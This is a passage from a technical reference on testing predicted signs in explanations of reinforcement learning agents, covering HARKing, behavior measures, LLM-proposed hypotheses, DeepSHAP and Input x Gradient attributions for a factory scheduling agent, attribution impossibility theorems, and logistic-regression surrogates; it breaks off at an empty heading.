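Kerr (1998) coined the term "HARKing", short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come first. *The Costs of HARKing* compares a researcher who does this to a Texan who shoots at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and claims to be a good shot. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) warns of HARKing in machine learning and quotes Kerr's remark that it "translates Type 1 errors into theory". A Type 1 error is a chance pattern mistaken for a real effect.

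Suppose ten features have no effect on an agent, and the sign each appears to have in a record is as random as a coin toss. Someone who predicts the signs beforehand will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, while someone who reads them off the record and then checks them against that same record will always get all ten right.

In the factory study, one of the two attribution methods suggested that having last made product 5 favors product 1. Fischer and colleagues found this plausible because the agent made product 1 only after product 5. The same method suggested that having last made product 5 counts against product 8, which they also found plausible because product 8 followed product 5 only twice. But product 1 followed product 5 only once. They could have used the record of decisions to justify either sign for either product. Predicting either sign from the reward function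 requires knowing the setup efforts for each pair of products.

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) stresses that confirmation bias and hindsight bias can lead researchers to reason this way unintentionally. Fischer and colleagues report their exploration in full. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) discusses a separate term, "transparently hypothesizing after the results are known", for researchers who openly say that their hypotheses came after the results. This openness lets readers give less weight to the agreement between a hypothesis and the results that suggested it, but that agreement still doesn't test the hypothesis.

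*The Costs of HARKing* argues that critics exaggerate the harm, because the supposed costs are misconceived, lack evidence or ignore safeguards such as peer review and public data. Those safeguards are less reassuring for a company's scheduling agent, because outsiders often can't get the network or its records. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that the rule that researchers may use data only once for testing is wrong when stated so generally. It quotes a narrower version, in which using data twice invalidates a test if the test statistic depends on how the researchers selected what to test.

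The narrower rule seems right. Under it, a developer can use the recorded week to check the minus sign for a product's own stock, because criticality is demand divided by stock and the sign follows from that formula whatever happened that week. The expectation that product 5's features should matter most came from counting lots in the record, so it needs other data. Selecting data can also mislead when the general idea came first. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in how neurons fire after some treatment, then split the neurons by their earlier activity and see an apparent rise in those that started low. Part of such a rise is to be expected without any treatment, because a neuron that happened to be quiet in the first measurement will tend to be less quiet in the second. Likewise, if a developer picks out the weeks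 in which the agent seemed to respond to stock, those weeks will support that hypothesis because of how they were chosen.

The simplest remedy is to write the signs down first. The 2025 paper on confirmatory research recommends a public registry that date-stamps the plan. A company could instead use a dated file that nobody may edit afterwards. The file should list each feature, action and sign, the states in which the sign should hold, and what would count as a failure. Without that last entry, the developers can still dismiss an awkward result as an exception.

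Fresh data is unusually easy to get here, because developers can run the agent in its simulator as often as they like. They should hold back whole weeks instead of randomly chosen rows, because consecutive decisions are so alike that a random split would put near-copies of the same state on both sides. This similarity also means that 103 decisions in seven runs contain much less information than 103 independent ones.

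Fischer and colleagues also looked at a second week, the closest their study comes to an independent test. But the agent made only products 4 and 5 that week, so the second week's record provides little evidence about when it makes products 1, 7 and 8. The researchers also advise that anyone who revises a hypothesis after a mismatch should test it again, preferably on new data. The first version of a hypothesis should also be tested this way if it came from the record.

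### Defining the behavior to be explained

The factory hypotheses are also vague about what they predict. Fischer and colleagues say that high demand should be "positively associated with production in the xAI [explainable AI] methods". Read literally, this predicts the output of an explanation method, but a developer mostly wants to know about the policy.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose a way to be more precise. The name stands for Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning. They define a *behavior measure* as any function that assigns a number to a policy,

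$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies and a larger number means that the policy shows the behavior more strongly. They want a behavior to consist of actions, to recur across episodes, to come in degrees and to be limited to certain situations. Their example is a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of queries. No single choice of the song needs explaining. The high rate does.

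A user chooses a fixed set of observations and averages some function of the policy's action probabilities over them. To measure tailgating, for instance, a user can collect situations where a car is close to the one ahead and average the probability that the agent does not slow down. The calculation requires no new simulation runs. A measure can also compare two situations or two actions.

For the factory agent, one could express the setup hypothesis as

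$$m_{\text{setup}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{s \in D} \left[ \pi(5 \mid s, \text{last}=5) - \pi(5 \mid s, \text{last}=8) \right]$$

Here $D$ is a fixed set of states in which the action mask allows both products, and $\pi(5 \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the agent makes product 5. The two terms differ only in which product the station made last. The hypothesis predicts that $m_{\text{setup}}$ is positive, and developers who use the same $D$ will agree on whether it is. A similar measure for criticality would compare the probability of product 8 at low and high stock.

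The results depend heavily on the choice of $D$, as Rachum and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure of overtaking, defined at a distance of 20 meters, could miss a policy that overtakes at 10 meters. If a policy never visits some of the chosen states, its action probabilities there may be arbitrary. Behaviors such as overtaking also involve several actions at different times, which a simple average over single states doesn't capture.

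The researchers demonstrate the idea with a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The reward penalizes collisions and gives smaller bonuses for speed and for keeping to the right. The agent first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, then sped up and had more collisions. The researchers picked six situations in which turning or accelerating had led to a crash within two time steps, averaged the policy's probabilities of taking those actions, and tracked this average through training. They attribute the extra collisions to the reward, saying that the gain from speed outweighed the collision penalties.

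The BXRL paper does not test that explanation with a new method. It describes how three existing methods could be adapted to explain a behavior measure, but implements none of these adaptations. BXRL therefore offers a clearer way to state what a hypothesis is about, but does not yet offer evidence that the resulting explanations are better.

### Hypotheses proposed by language models

Fischer and colleagues list as a limitation that experts must write the hypotheses by hand. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to propose them from an agent's behavior.

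Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, recorded 50 episodes for each of seven agents in small grid worlds, turned every observation and action into a sentence, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to summarize each agent's policy. For an agent that had to unlock a door, the summary described the agent as turning towards the nearest key or door once it had identified one. The summaries largely agreed with those of six reinforcement learning experts. However, *SySLLM* warns that language models can produce plausible descriptions that don't match the agent.

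Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by fitting a decision tree to the agent's choices and giving the language model only the branch that applied. In one test, a simulated rescue worker made moves that fitted two strategies, exploring first or clearing rubble first. In 20 such cases where the agent was exploring first, the explanations named the right strategy 90% of the time. When the model was given raw sequences of states and actions instead, it never named the right strategy. Even with the tree, it identified the agent's specific goal in only 35% of the cases. The method assumes that the reward function is unknown, so the model had to guess at information that an agent's designers could usually look up.

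Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, gave the language model the smaller job of turning a user's question into a database query. A clustering algorithm then finds the conditions under which the agent usually takes an action. They had tried using three open language models to put the data into words, but the models left out information and made mistakes.

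In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model they had trained by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. To get one set of hypotheses, they had a model summarize each game and then each batch of games, and Claude Opus 4.5 used the summaries to propose 14 ways in which the agent's behavior had changed during training. They got another set from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more or less common during training and had a language model group similar ones into hypotheses.

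Three developers of the game environment rated the summary-based hypotheses highest, calling 90% of them helpful, compared with 85% of those from grouped features. The researchers then tested whether each hypothesis helped a language model tell early excerpts from late ones. Only 3 of the 14 summary-based hypotheses helped significantly, compared with 26 of the 29 from grouped features. Human volunteers became more accurate with 1 of 6 summary-based hypotheses and 7 of 12 from grouped features. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long (a few paragraphs), which put hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. Still, the experts' approval was a poor guide to whether a hypothesis would predict anything, which is a reason to be cautious about planners' approval in the factory too.

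The Diplomacy study also shows that observation can reveal behavior the reward function gives no reason to expect. The agent received a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent during certain phases, so one could have predicted that it would send too many, and it did learn to send duplicates. But it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The researchers noticed this only while looking through the agent's behavior by hand.

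Other systems build the test into the search for hypotheses. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about an agent before seeing it act, and the system updates their probabilities after each action. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, have a language model write short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions. Each program $\lambda$ then gets a weight proportional to

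$$p(\lambda) \prod_t p(a_t \mid o_t, \lambda)$$

where $p(\lambda)$ is its prior probability, $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did. A program assigns probability $1-\epsilon$ to the action it predicts and divides $\epsilon$ among the rest. In a grid world and a household simulator, the weighted programs predicted agents' later actions up to 50% more accurately than competing methods. By contrast, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), which concerns mistakes in puzzles and not reinforcement learning agents, has a language model edit a correct program until it reproduces a wrong answer. A program found that way is bound to fit the answer it came from, so only other answers can test it.

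In the factory example, Jha and colleagues' formula can be used to calculate how strongly a decision favors one program over another. Suppose one program always repeats the last product and another always makes the most critical one, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and eight possible actions. If the agent switches from product 5 to product 8, the most critical product, the second program gives this choice a probability of 0.9 and the first gives it $0.1/7$. The odds shift by a factor of 63 in favor of the second program. For a lot of product 5 that both programs predict, the factor is 1, so even 33 such lots in a row would not change the odds.

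## Checking predicted signs with feature attributions

Fischer and colleagues computed feature attributions for the factory agent with two methods, DeepSHAP and Input x Gradient, and compared the results with their two hypotheses. The methods measure different things. If low stock of a product makes the agent more likely to produce it, DeepSHAP typically gives the low stock a positive number and Input x Gradient gives it a negative one. Both are consistent with the predicted minus sign, so readers need to know how each method works before comparing the results.

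### Shapley values

DeepSHAP approximates *Shapley values*, which come from a 1953 proposal for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among its contributors. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a 100-member parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can, so each party has a Shapley value of one third.

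In a neural network, the features take the place of the parties. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(C)$ the network's output when only the features in the set $C$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

This is the same as revealing the features one by one, noting how much the output changes when feature $i$ is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

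Suppose the agent makes product 8 with a probability of 0.10 if we know nothing about the state. The probability is 0.40 if we know only that product 8's stock is low, 0.30 if we know only that the station last made product 8, and 0.90 if we know both. Revealing the low stock adds 0.30 if we reveal it first and 0.60 if we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Revealing the last product adds 0.20 or 0.50, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10.

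Shapley values always add up in this way. A feature that never changes the output gets zero, and two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same value. The values also combine sensibly when two policies are mixed. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other way of dividing an action's probability among the features has all these properties. This is a good argument that Shapley values divide the probability fairly, but someone testing a predicted sign may need something other than a fair division.

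The definition doesn't specify the network's output when some inputs are unknown. SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, replaces the unknown inputs with values from *background data*, a sample of other states, and averages the outputs. An exact calculation for the factory agent's 33 inputs would cover $2^{33}$ combinations of known and unknown inputs, about 8.6 billion per decision, so in practice people approximate the result.

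### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is a fast approximation for neural networks. It builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each neuron with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back through the network layer by layer. DeepSHAP takes the reference from the background data. For one simple component of the network, the attribution is approximately

$$\phi_i \approx m_i \left(x_i - E[x_i]\right)$$

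where $x_i$ is the feature's value, $E[x_i]$ is its average in the background data and $m_i$ is the change in output per unit of change in the feature. The result approximates the Shapley value if the features are independent of each other and the network is close to linear between the reference and the current state.

For example, suppose the network's score for making product 8 falls by 2 for each unit of product 8's stock, and this stock averages 0.5 in the background data. When the agent switched to product 8 in the recorded week, the stock was 0.174, so its attribution would be $-2 \times (0.174 - 0.5) = 0.652$. At a stock of 0.8, it would be −0.6. Over many decisions, the predicted minus sign therefore appears as positive attributions for low values of the feature and negative attributions for high values. A single attribution isn't enough to determine the sign, because it also depends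 on the background average. If that average were 0.1, the same network would give an attribution of −0.148 at a stock of 0.174.

Fischer and colleagues looked for this pattern by eye. In their plots, each dot is a decision, positioned by the feature's attribution and colored by the feature's value.

### Input x Gradient

Input x Gradient multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to it:

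$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $S$ is the network's output for the action in question. With the same slope (−2) and stock (0.174), the attribution is −0.348. The factory agent's inputs are never negative, so at each decision the attribution has the same sign as the slope, and we can compare it directly with the predicted sign. Computing the attribution requires no background data.

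Input x Gradient multiplies each feature's value by its slope, so a feature equal to zero gets an attribution of zero, however steep the slope is. If the buffer ran out of product 8, the agent would have the strongest possible reason to make it, but the empty stock would get an attribution of zero. In the recorded week, 11 of the 33 inputs were zero at practically every decision: the 24-hour demands for the four products the agent never made, the demands to the end of the week for three of those products, and the four inputs that record whether each was the last product made. None of these inputs could appear among the important features.

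The multiplication also gives larger inputs larger attributions for the same slope. Product 5's stock was about 0.31 at several decisions, so an attribution of −0.17 implies a slope of about −0.55. Product 6's stock was nearly full, so an attribution of −0.06 implies a slope of only about −0.06. Product 5's slope is therefore about nine times as steep as product 6's, although its attribution is only about three times as large.

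Slopes are also close to zero when the agent is nearly certain. Suppose an agent chooses between two products and makes the first with probability $p$. If one more unit of stock lowers the first product's score by 2, the slope of the probability is $-2p(1-p)$, which is −0.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only −0.002 at $p = 0.999$. Multiplying a slope this small by the input still gives nearly zero, although Fischer and colleagues list detecting such saturation as an advantage of this method over using the slope alone. DeepSHAP is less vulnerable because it compares the current output with a distant reference.

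### The results by product

The explanation software could not read the custom format of the agent's original network, so Fischer and colleagues built a network with the same structure and copied the trained weights into it. The copy's output differed from the original's at five decisions, about 5% of the record. A faithful copy should give identical outputs, so the cause may have been something outside the weights, such as the action mask or a random element in the original agent's choices. Five mismatches have little effect on general patterns in product 5's 66 or more lots. But the agent changed products only six times all week, and mismatches at those decisions would affect the most informative part of the record.

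DeepSHAP's results for product 5 agreed well with the hypotheses. Low stock of product 5 favored making it, as did having just made it. Ample stocks of products 1, 7 and 8 also favored making product 5, while high 24-hour demand for product 8 counted against it. For product 1, low stock and having just made the product favored making it, and most other features had attributions near zero.

For product 8, the effect of its own stock had the predicted sign. Fischer and colleagues found its setup pattern odd because most dots showed that *not* having just made product 8 counted against it, and only a few showed that having just made it counted in its favor. The station had just made product 8 at about 12 of the 103 decisions, so this input averages about 0.12. Under the DeepSHAP formula, a single positive slope then gives the other 91 decisions a small negative attribution and the 12 a positive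 one about seven times as large.

One result for product 8 went against the prediction. Higher demand for product 1 until the end of the week favored making product 8, although the predicted effect was slightly negative. Fischer and colleagues explain that demand in the next 24 hours is more urgent. This could explain why the later demand had little influence, but not why the influence was positive.

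Product 7 had too few lots to show a clear pattern. Ample stock counted against making more of it, as predicted, but there was almost no sign that low stock favored making it.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that Input x Gradient supports both hypotheses for products 1 and 5, but only the criticality hypothesis for products 7 and 8. They call product 8's attributions too low for a firm conclusion. In their tables, however, the largest attribution in magnitude is −0.178 for product 8 and −0.17 for product 5.

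The result for product 8 is also weaker evidence against the setup hypothesis than it seems. The attribution for having last made product 8 isn't among the ten largest for making it again, but the effect could still be fairly strong whenever it applies. If the published figures are averages over the week, an attribution of 0.1 at each of the 12 relevant decisions would average out at 0.0117, just below the tenth-largest figure of 0.0118.

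The text and the tables disagree in two other places. Fischer and colleagues count product 6's stock as support for the criticality hypothesis because, they say, ample stock of it favored making product 5. The table gives it an attribution of −0.06, which means it weighed against making product 5. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis either, because the reward function implies no particular sign for product 6's stock.

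The other discrepancy concerns product 3. Fischer and colleagues expected products the agent never made to have little importance, and the attributions for products 2, 4 and 6 are below 0.0001. But the largest attribution for product 3, which the agent also never made, is −0.066, about the same size as product 7's largest, 0.067. For product 3, they claim support only from DeepSHAP. The action mask may explain the exception, since it would have blocked product 3 even if the network gave it a substantial probability. In that case, the attributions describe the network before masking rather than the masked agent that ran the line.

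### Counting the signs

Fischer and colleagues assessed the agreement qualitatively. The count below is this reference's own, based on their Input x Gradient tables, which list the ten largest attributions for each product. It compares each attribution's sign with the one derived from the reward function. It omits the buffer's overall fill level, which has no predicted sign.

The middle column is based on the assumption that ample stock of any other product should favor a given product. The last column excludes the stocks of products 2, 3, 4 and 6, for which there was no prediction because they had almost no demand.

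| Product to be made | Matches, all stocks counted | Matches, stocks without demand dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 8 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| 7 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Total | 31 of 38 | 25 of 26 |

The one remaining mismatch is that product 7's own demand until the end of the week counts slightly against making it, with an attribution of −0.008.

The 12 dropped signs are a useful comparison group. Six match and six don't, as we'd expect by chance. So the signs match almost perfectly where the reward function implies a particular sign, but only at chance level where it doesn't. This is better evidence than the total alone, because if the method generally tended to produce pluses for other products' stocks, that would have shown up in both groups.

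The matches are much weaker evidence than a coin-toss calculation would suggest, mainly because the signs are not independent. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 25 or more of the 26 would match about once in 2.5 million attempts.

The most direct dependence is between products. If the network's outputs are probabilities, they always add up to 1, so anything that makes one product less likely must make others more likely by the same total amount. For each feature, the attributions for the eight actions then add up to zero. The published figures fit this closely. Product 8's stock has attributions of −0.178 for product 8, 0.12 for product 5, 0.067 for product 7 and −0.019 for product 3. These add up to −0.01, and the unlisted attributions could make up the rest. Once we know that ample stock of product 8 counts against making product 8, it is not very surprising that it favors products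 5 and 7. Many of the 26 signs are related in this way, because they come from only 12 features.

Those features are also related, because the demand inputs already account for stock. A product's stock and its remaining demand therefore tend to move in opposite directions, and a network can use either in place of the other. All 26 signs also describe one trained network, so they are weak evidence about whether another network trained with the same reward would behave the same way.

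A coin toss is also a very weak baseline. An agent that had learned to respond to low stock but not to the criticality ratio would match the predicted stock signs just as well. The count is good evidence that this network responds to stocks and demands in the expected directions, but it can't establish that the network calculates anything like criticality.

### The second week

Fischer and colleagues repeated the analysis for their second week, in which the agent made 37 lots of product 4 and 30 of product 5. The rebuilt network's output differed from the original's at two of these 67 decisions. They report that the DeepSHAP attributions again matched their hypotheses and that the Input x Gradient attributions did not.

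The results for individual products are more mixed. DeepSHAP agreed with the predictions for product 5, where low stock, high 24-hour demand and having just made the product all favored making it. But for product 4, higher stock seemed to favor making more, which contradicts the criticality hypothesis. Fischer and colleagues explain this with the setup hypothesis, because the agent made 36 of the 37 lots without interruption. But the setup penalty gives no reason for higher stock to favor production. More likely, stock built up during the long run, and DeepSHAP, which handles related inputs poorly, assigned to stock some of the effect of the last product made.

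Counted the same way, the Input x Gradient attributions match eight of the nine predicted signs for product 5 in the second week. This is as good as the result for product 1 in the first week, so it is hard to see why the method should count as having failed. The matches include a negative attribution for demand for product 8 and a positive one for ample stock of it. Fischer and colleagues say that product 7's stock had conflicting effects on products 4 and 5, but its attribution is positive in both tables.

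The main problem is product 4. Seven of its nine signs match the predictions, but the largest attribution is only about 0.000000004, even though the agent made the product at more than half of the decisions. Saturation would produce this result. If the network was almost certain to make product 4 during its long run and almost certain not to make it afterwards, small changes to the inputs would barely have changed that probability. The attributions would then be tiny whether or not the features mattered. Finding out whether they did would require examining the scores the network computes before turning them into probabilities, or making larger changes to the inputs.

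### Features that vary together

Filling in unknown features from background data can create states that never occur. For example, if a station last made product 5 in one background state and product 8 in another, combining the two can produce a station that last made both products, or neither. The network was never trained on such states, so its output there is arbitrary. Fischer and colleagues blame dependence between features for a few unrealistic points in their DeepSHAP plots.

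The alternative is to fill in only values that occur together with the known features. Beechey and colleagues prefer this *conditional* approach because they think a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. When some features are unknown, they define the agent's behavior as the average of its action probabilities over the states it visits that share the known features. Of all policies that use only the known features, this one is closest to the agent's original policy in mean squared error.

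The conditional approach can give credit to features that the policy ignores. Beechey and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that passes two junctions. It turns right at the first, where a sign points right and says 10 miles, and left at the second, where a sign points left and says 2 miles. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so the conditional approach splits the credit equally between them, even if the policy uses only the arrow. For the first junction, the probability of turning right increases from 0.5 to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. Filling in the features independently would give the arrow the full 0.5 and the distance nothing, but it requires evaluating the policy on a sign that points left and says 10 miles, which doesn't exist.

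The predicted signs in the factory describe the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, so the independent approach suits them better, as long as the network behaves sensibly in the artificial states. Under the conditional approach, "low stock of product 8" would also get credit for the high remaining demand that usually comes with it. Its attribution might then have the predicted sign even if the network had learned to use demand alone.

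*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that correlated features are a problem for attributions in general. It proves that attributions to single features can fail for very simple functions when just one group of features is correlated, and proposes attributions to groups of features instead. For the factory, a natural group would be a product's stock and demand. A group attribution could test whether product 8's overall situation influenced the agent, but it would be less useful for testing signs, because stock and demand have opposite predicted signs.

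### Attributions to a choice and to a value

Feature attributions mean different things depending on whether the network outputs the probability of an action or an estimate of future reward. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining an agent's behavior, its outcomes, and predictions of those outcomes. They say earlier applications of Shapley values often didn't make clear which of these they were explaining.

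In their car example, the arrow determines which way the car turns at the first junction, but both routes to the destination are equally long. The arrow therefore strongly influences the choice but doesn't affect the expected reward. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 for each action and gets 10 for reaching its destination, so the correct turn yields 9 and the wrong one −1. Choosing at random gives an expected reward of 4. For a car that relies only on the arrow, the arrow's Shapley value for the expected reward is $9 - 4 = 5$.

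The opposite case is common in the factory, where high demand for all products has a large attribution to the expected reward but favors no product over another. The sign predictions are about the agent's choices, so Fischer and colleagues were right to examine the outputs for the actions. But the reasons behind the predictions are about expected penalties, which these attributions don't measure. A matching sign shows that low stock made the agent more likely to make product 8, but not whether doing so reduced its penalties.

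### Why an attribution can have the wrong sign

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines whether attributions can show if a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, which is what one needs to know to check a predicted sign. Its main theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the background data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

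Suppose someone uses a fixed rule to turn the attributions at one state into a verdict of "rises" or "falls". The *sensitivity* and *specificity* of the rule are the rates of correct verdicts it can guarantee for models of each kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin guarantees 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem requires that the possible models include fairly simple piecewise linear ones, which neural networks can easily represent, and that the background data includes values some distance from the state in question.

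The proof works by changing the model far from that state. For example, suppose a network's only input is product 8's stock, currently 0.3, and the background has two equally common values, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Stock | Probability of making product 8, network A | Probability of making product 8, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both networks have an average output of 0.4 over the background, so the attribution at a stock of 0.3 is 0.1 for both. But around that point, increasing the stock lowers the probability in network A and raises it in network B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any attribution and any two local behaviors.

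The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output. SHAP's predictions were about as accurate as guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

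These results are evidence against reading the sign of a single SHAP value as the sign of an effect, but they apply less directly to Fischer and colleagues' analysis, which looked at DeepSHAP values over a whole week. The pattern of values contains more information than any one value. In the example above, the attribution at a stock of 0.1 is 0.3 for network A and −0.1 for network B, so plotting both points would tell the networks apart. With 33 interacting inputs, the pattern is harder to read and offers no guarantee, but the theorem does not describe this situation.

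Input x Gradient generally isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For a positive input, its sign is the sign of the slope, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that the slope is reliable for questions about small enough changes. Small changes are relevant in the factory, where one lot of product 8 raised its stock only from 0.174 to 0.200. Input x Gradient is therefore sounder than DeepSHAP for checking a sign at a single decision, although Fischer and colleagues prefer DeepSHAP. It is less reliable for the weekly figure, because a few steep slopes can outweigh many shallow ones in the other direction.

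*Sum-of-Parts* argues that the situation is in one respect worse than the theorem shows, because Bilodeau and colleagues rely on models with many bends, whereas its own results concern very simple functions. It also criticizes them for offering no clear way forward. That seems unfair, because they recommend changing the feature, running the model again and seeing what happens. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether any of ten features has a noticeable effect on a model whose output can't change too abruptly. For a small scheduling network, this takes very little computing time, and such experiments test a sign much more directly than attributions can.

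### Attributions without predictions

Two other studies from 2025 used SHAP on agents with several reward terms, without writing down predictions first. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization* (Stobert, Lademann et al., 2025) studies an agent that controls the cooling system of a metalworking plant in simulation. The agent has 36 inputs and 13 outputs, which switch pumps, cooling towers and chillers on and off and set two valves. Its reward penalizes energy costs, temperatures outside the permitted range, frequent switching and some undesired system states. Compared with conventional control, the agent cut energy costs by 29% in the year used for training and by 15.7% in the following year.

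The researchers computed SHAP values for one hot September day and focused on one of the two chillers. The agent was *less* likely to switch the chiller on when water came back warmer from the production machines, which looks wrong for a cooling system. The researchers explain that the effect depends on the temperature of the water arriving from the cooling towers. If the two temperatures are far apart, the plant can get rid of heat through the towers alone, which is cheaper.

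The explanation makes physical sense and fits the SHAP values for the two temperatures taken together. But the researchers came up with it after seeing the result. If the values had pointed the other way, the researchers could have said that warmer water needs more cooling. If they had written the hypothesis down in advance, it would have been that the two temperatures have opposite signs, and they could have tested it on data from other days.

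Since the reward penalizes energy costs, a developer might well have predicted that a high electricity price makes the agent less likely to run the chiller. But SHAP ranked the price among the least influential inputs. Stobert and colleagues conclude that temperatures inside the system matter more than outside signals. If the developer had written down the prediction beforehand, the same result would have contradicted it and given them a reason to investigate. The agent may have had little freedom to shift cooling to cheaper hours, or it may have missed a chance to save money, and one day of data isn't enough to tell which.

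In *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence for RL-based Networking Solutions*, Murcia, Caicedo and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that chooses routes through a computer network. Its reward is a cost that it tries to minimize, with terms for available bandwidth, delay and lost data. They fitted a model made of decision trees to the agent's value estimates and applied SHAP to that model, so the attributions explain the value estimates rather than the agent's choice of route.

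The researchers draw contradictory conclusions about bandwidth from two plots of the same fitted model. From the SHAP plot, they conclude that more available bandwidth lowers the estimated cost. From a second plot, which shows how the average estimate changes as one feature varies, they conclude that a higher bandwidth value raises it. The feature's scale probably explains the contradiction. The cost should fall as bandwidth grows, but the formula adds the normalized bandwidth with a positive weight, so a high normalized value may mean little available bandwidth. If the researchers had written down a predicted sign before looking at either plot, they would have had to work out what a high value means.

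Murcia and colleagues then used the attributions to change the reward, which had weighted bandwidth, delay and losses equally. Because bandwidth seemed most important and losses least, they tried weights such as 0.6 for bandwidth, 0.3 for delay and 0.1 for losses. Average delay fell by up to 19% in heavy traffic, but in light traffic the original agent's delay was lower, also by up to about 19%. They chose the final weights by experimenting with different values, so the improvement shows that those weights work well in heavy traffic, not that the attributions were right. An agent's heavy use of a feature is also a poor reason to reward that feature more.

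## Checking predicted signs with models fitted to the agent's choices

Feature attributions require access to the trained network. Someone who has only the decision record can still test predicted signs by fitting a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the agent's choices. Fischer and colleagues suggest a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, as a fallback. They warn that it reveals only a limited amount about the agent, because the agent used a different model. A random forest also has no coefficients, so regression models are better suited to testing predicted signs.

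### Coefficients and odds

Suppose the action mask allows only products 5 and 8. Logistic regression models the probability $p$ that the agent makes product 5 as

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the *odds*, which are 3 at a probability of 75%. Raising $x_1$ by one unit, with the other features fixed, multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_1}$, the *odds ratio*. A predicted plus sign means we predict that $\beta_1$ is above zero.

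With more than two actions, the multinomial version gives each action $a$ its own score $f_a(x) = \beta_{a0} + \beta_{a1}x_1 + \dots$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_a(x)}}{\sum_b e^{f_b(x)}}$$

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give an example from LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with three engines. In one state, the scores are 0.82 for the left engine, 0.62 for the right, 0.50 for the main engine and −1.93 for firing none. The corresponding probabilities are about 38%, 31%, 28% and 2%.

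Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so analysts set one action's coefficients to zero and measure the others against it. This makes single coefficients easy to misread. The slope of an action's probability is

$$\frac{\partial P(a \mid x)}{\partial x_i} = P(a \mid x)\left[\beta_{ai} - \sum_b P(b \mid x)\,\beta_{bi}\right]$$

A feature can have a positive coefficient for product 8 and still make product 8 less likely, if the feature's coefficient for a more common product is larger. A predicted plus sign for action $a$ means that an increase in feature $i$ makes $a$ more likely relative to every alternative $b$, so the test should use the differences $\beta_{ai} - \beta_{bi}$.

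Fitting means finding the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. This problem is convex, so any local optimum the software finds is also a global optimum. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) uses this convexity to fit learning models to recorded choices by relaxing the models into a multinomial logistic regression.

Each estimate $\hat\beta$ has a standard error $s$ and a 95% confidence interval of $\hat\beta \pm 1.96s$. The data support a predicted plus sign if the whole interval is above zero and contradict it if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval includes zero, the test is inconclusive. Counting the signs of attributions never gives an inconclusive result, because even a tiny attribution counts as a match or a mismatch.

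### An example for the setup hypothesis

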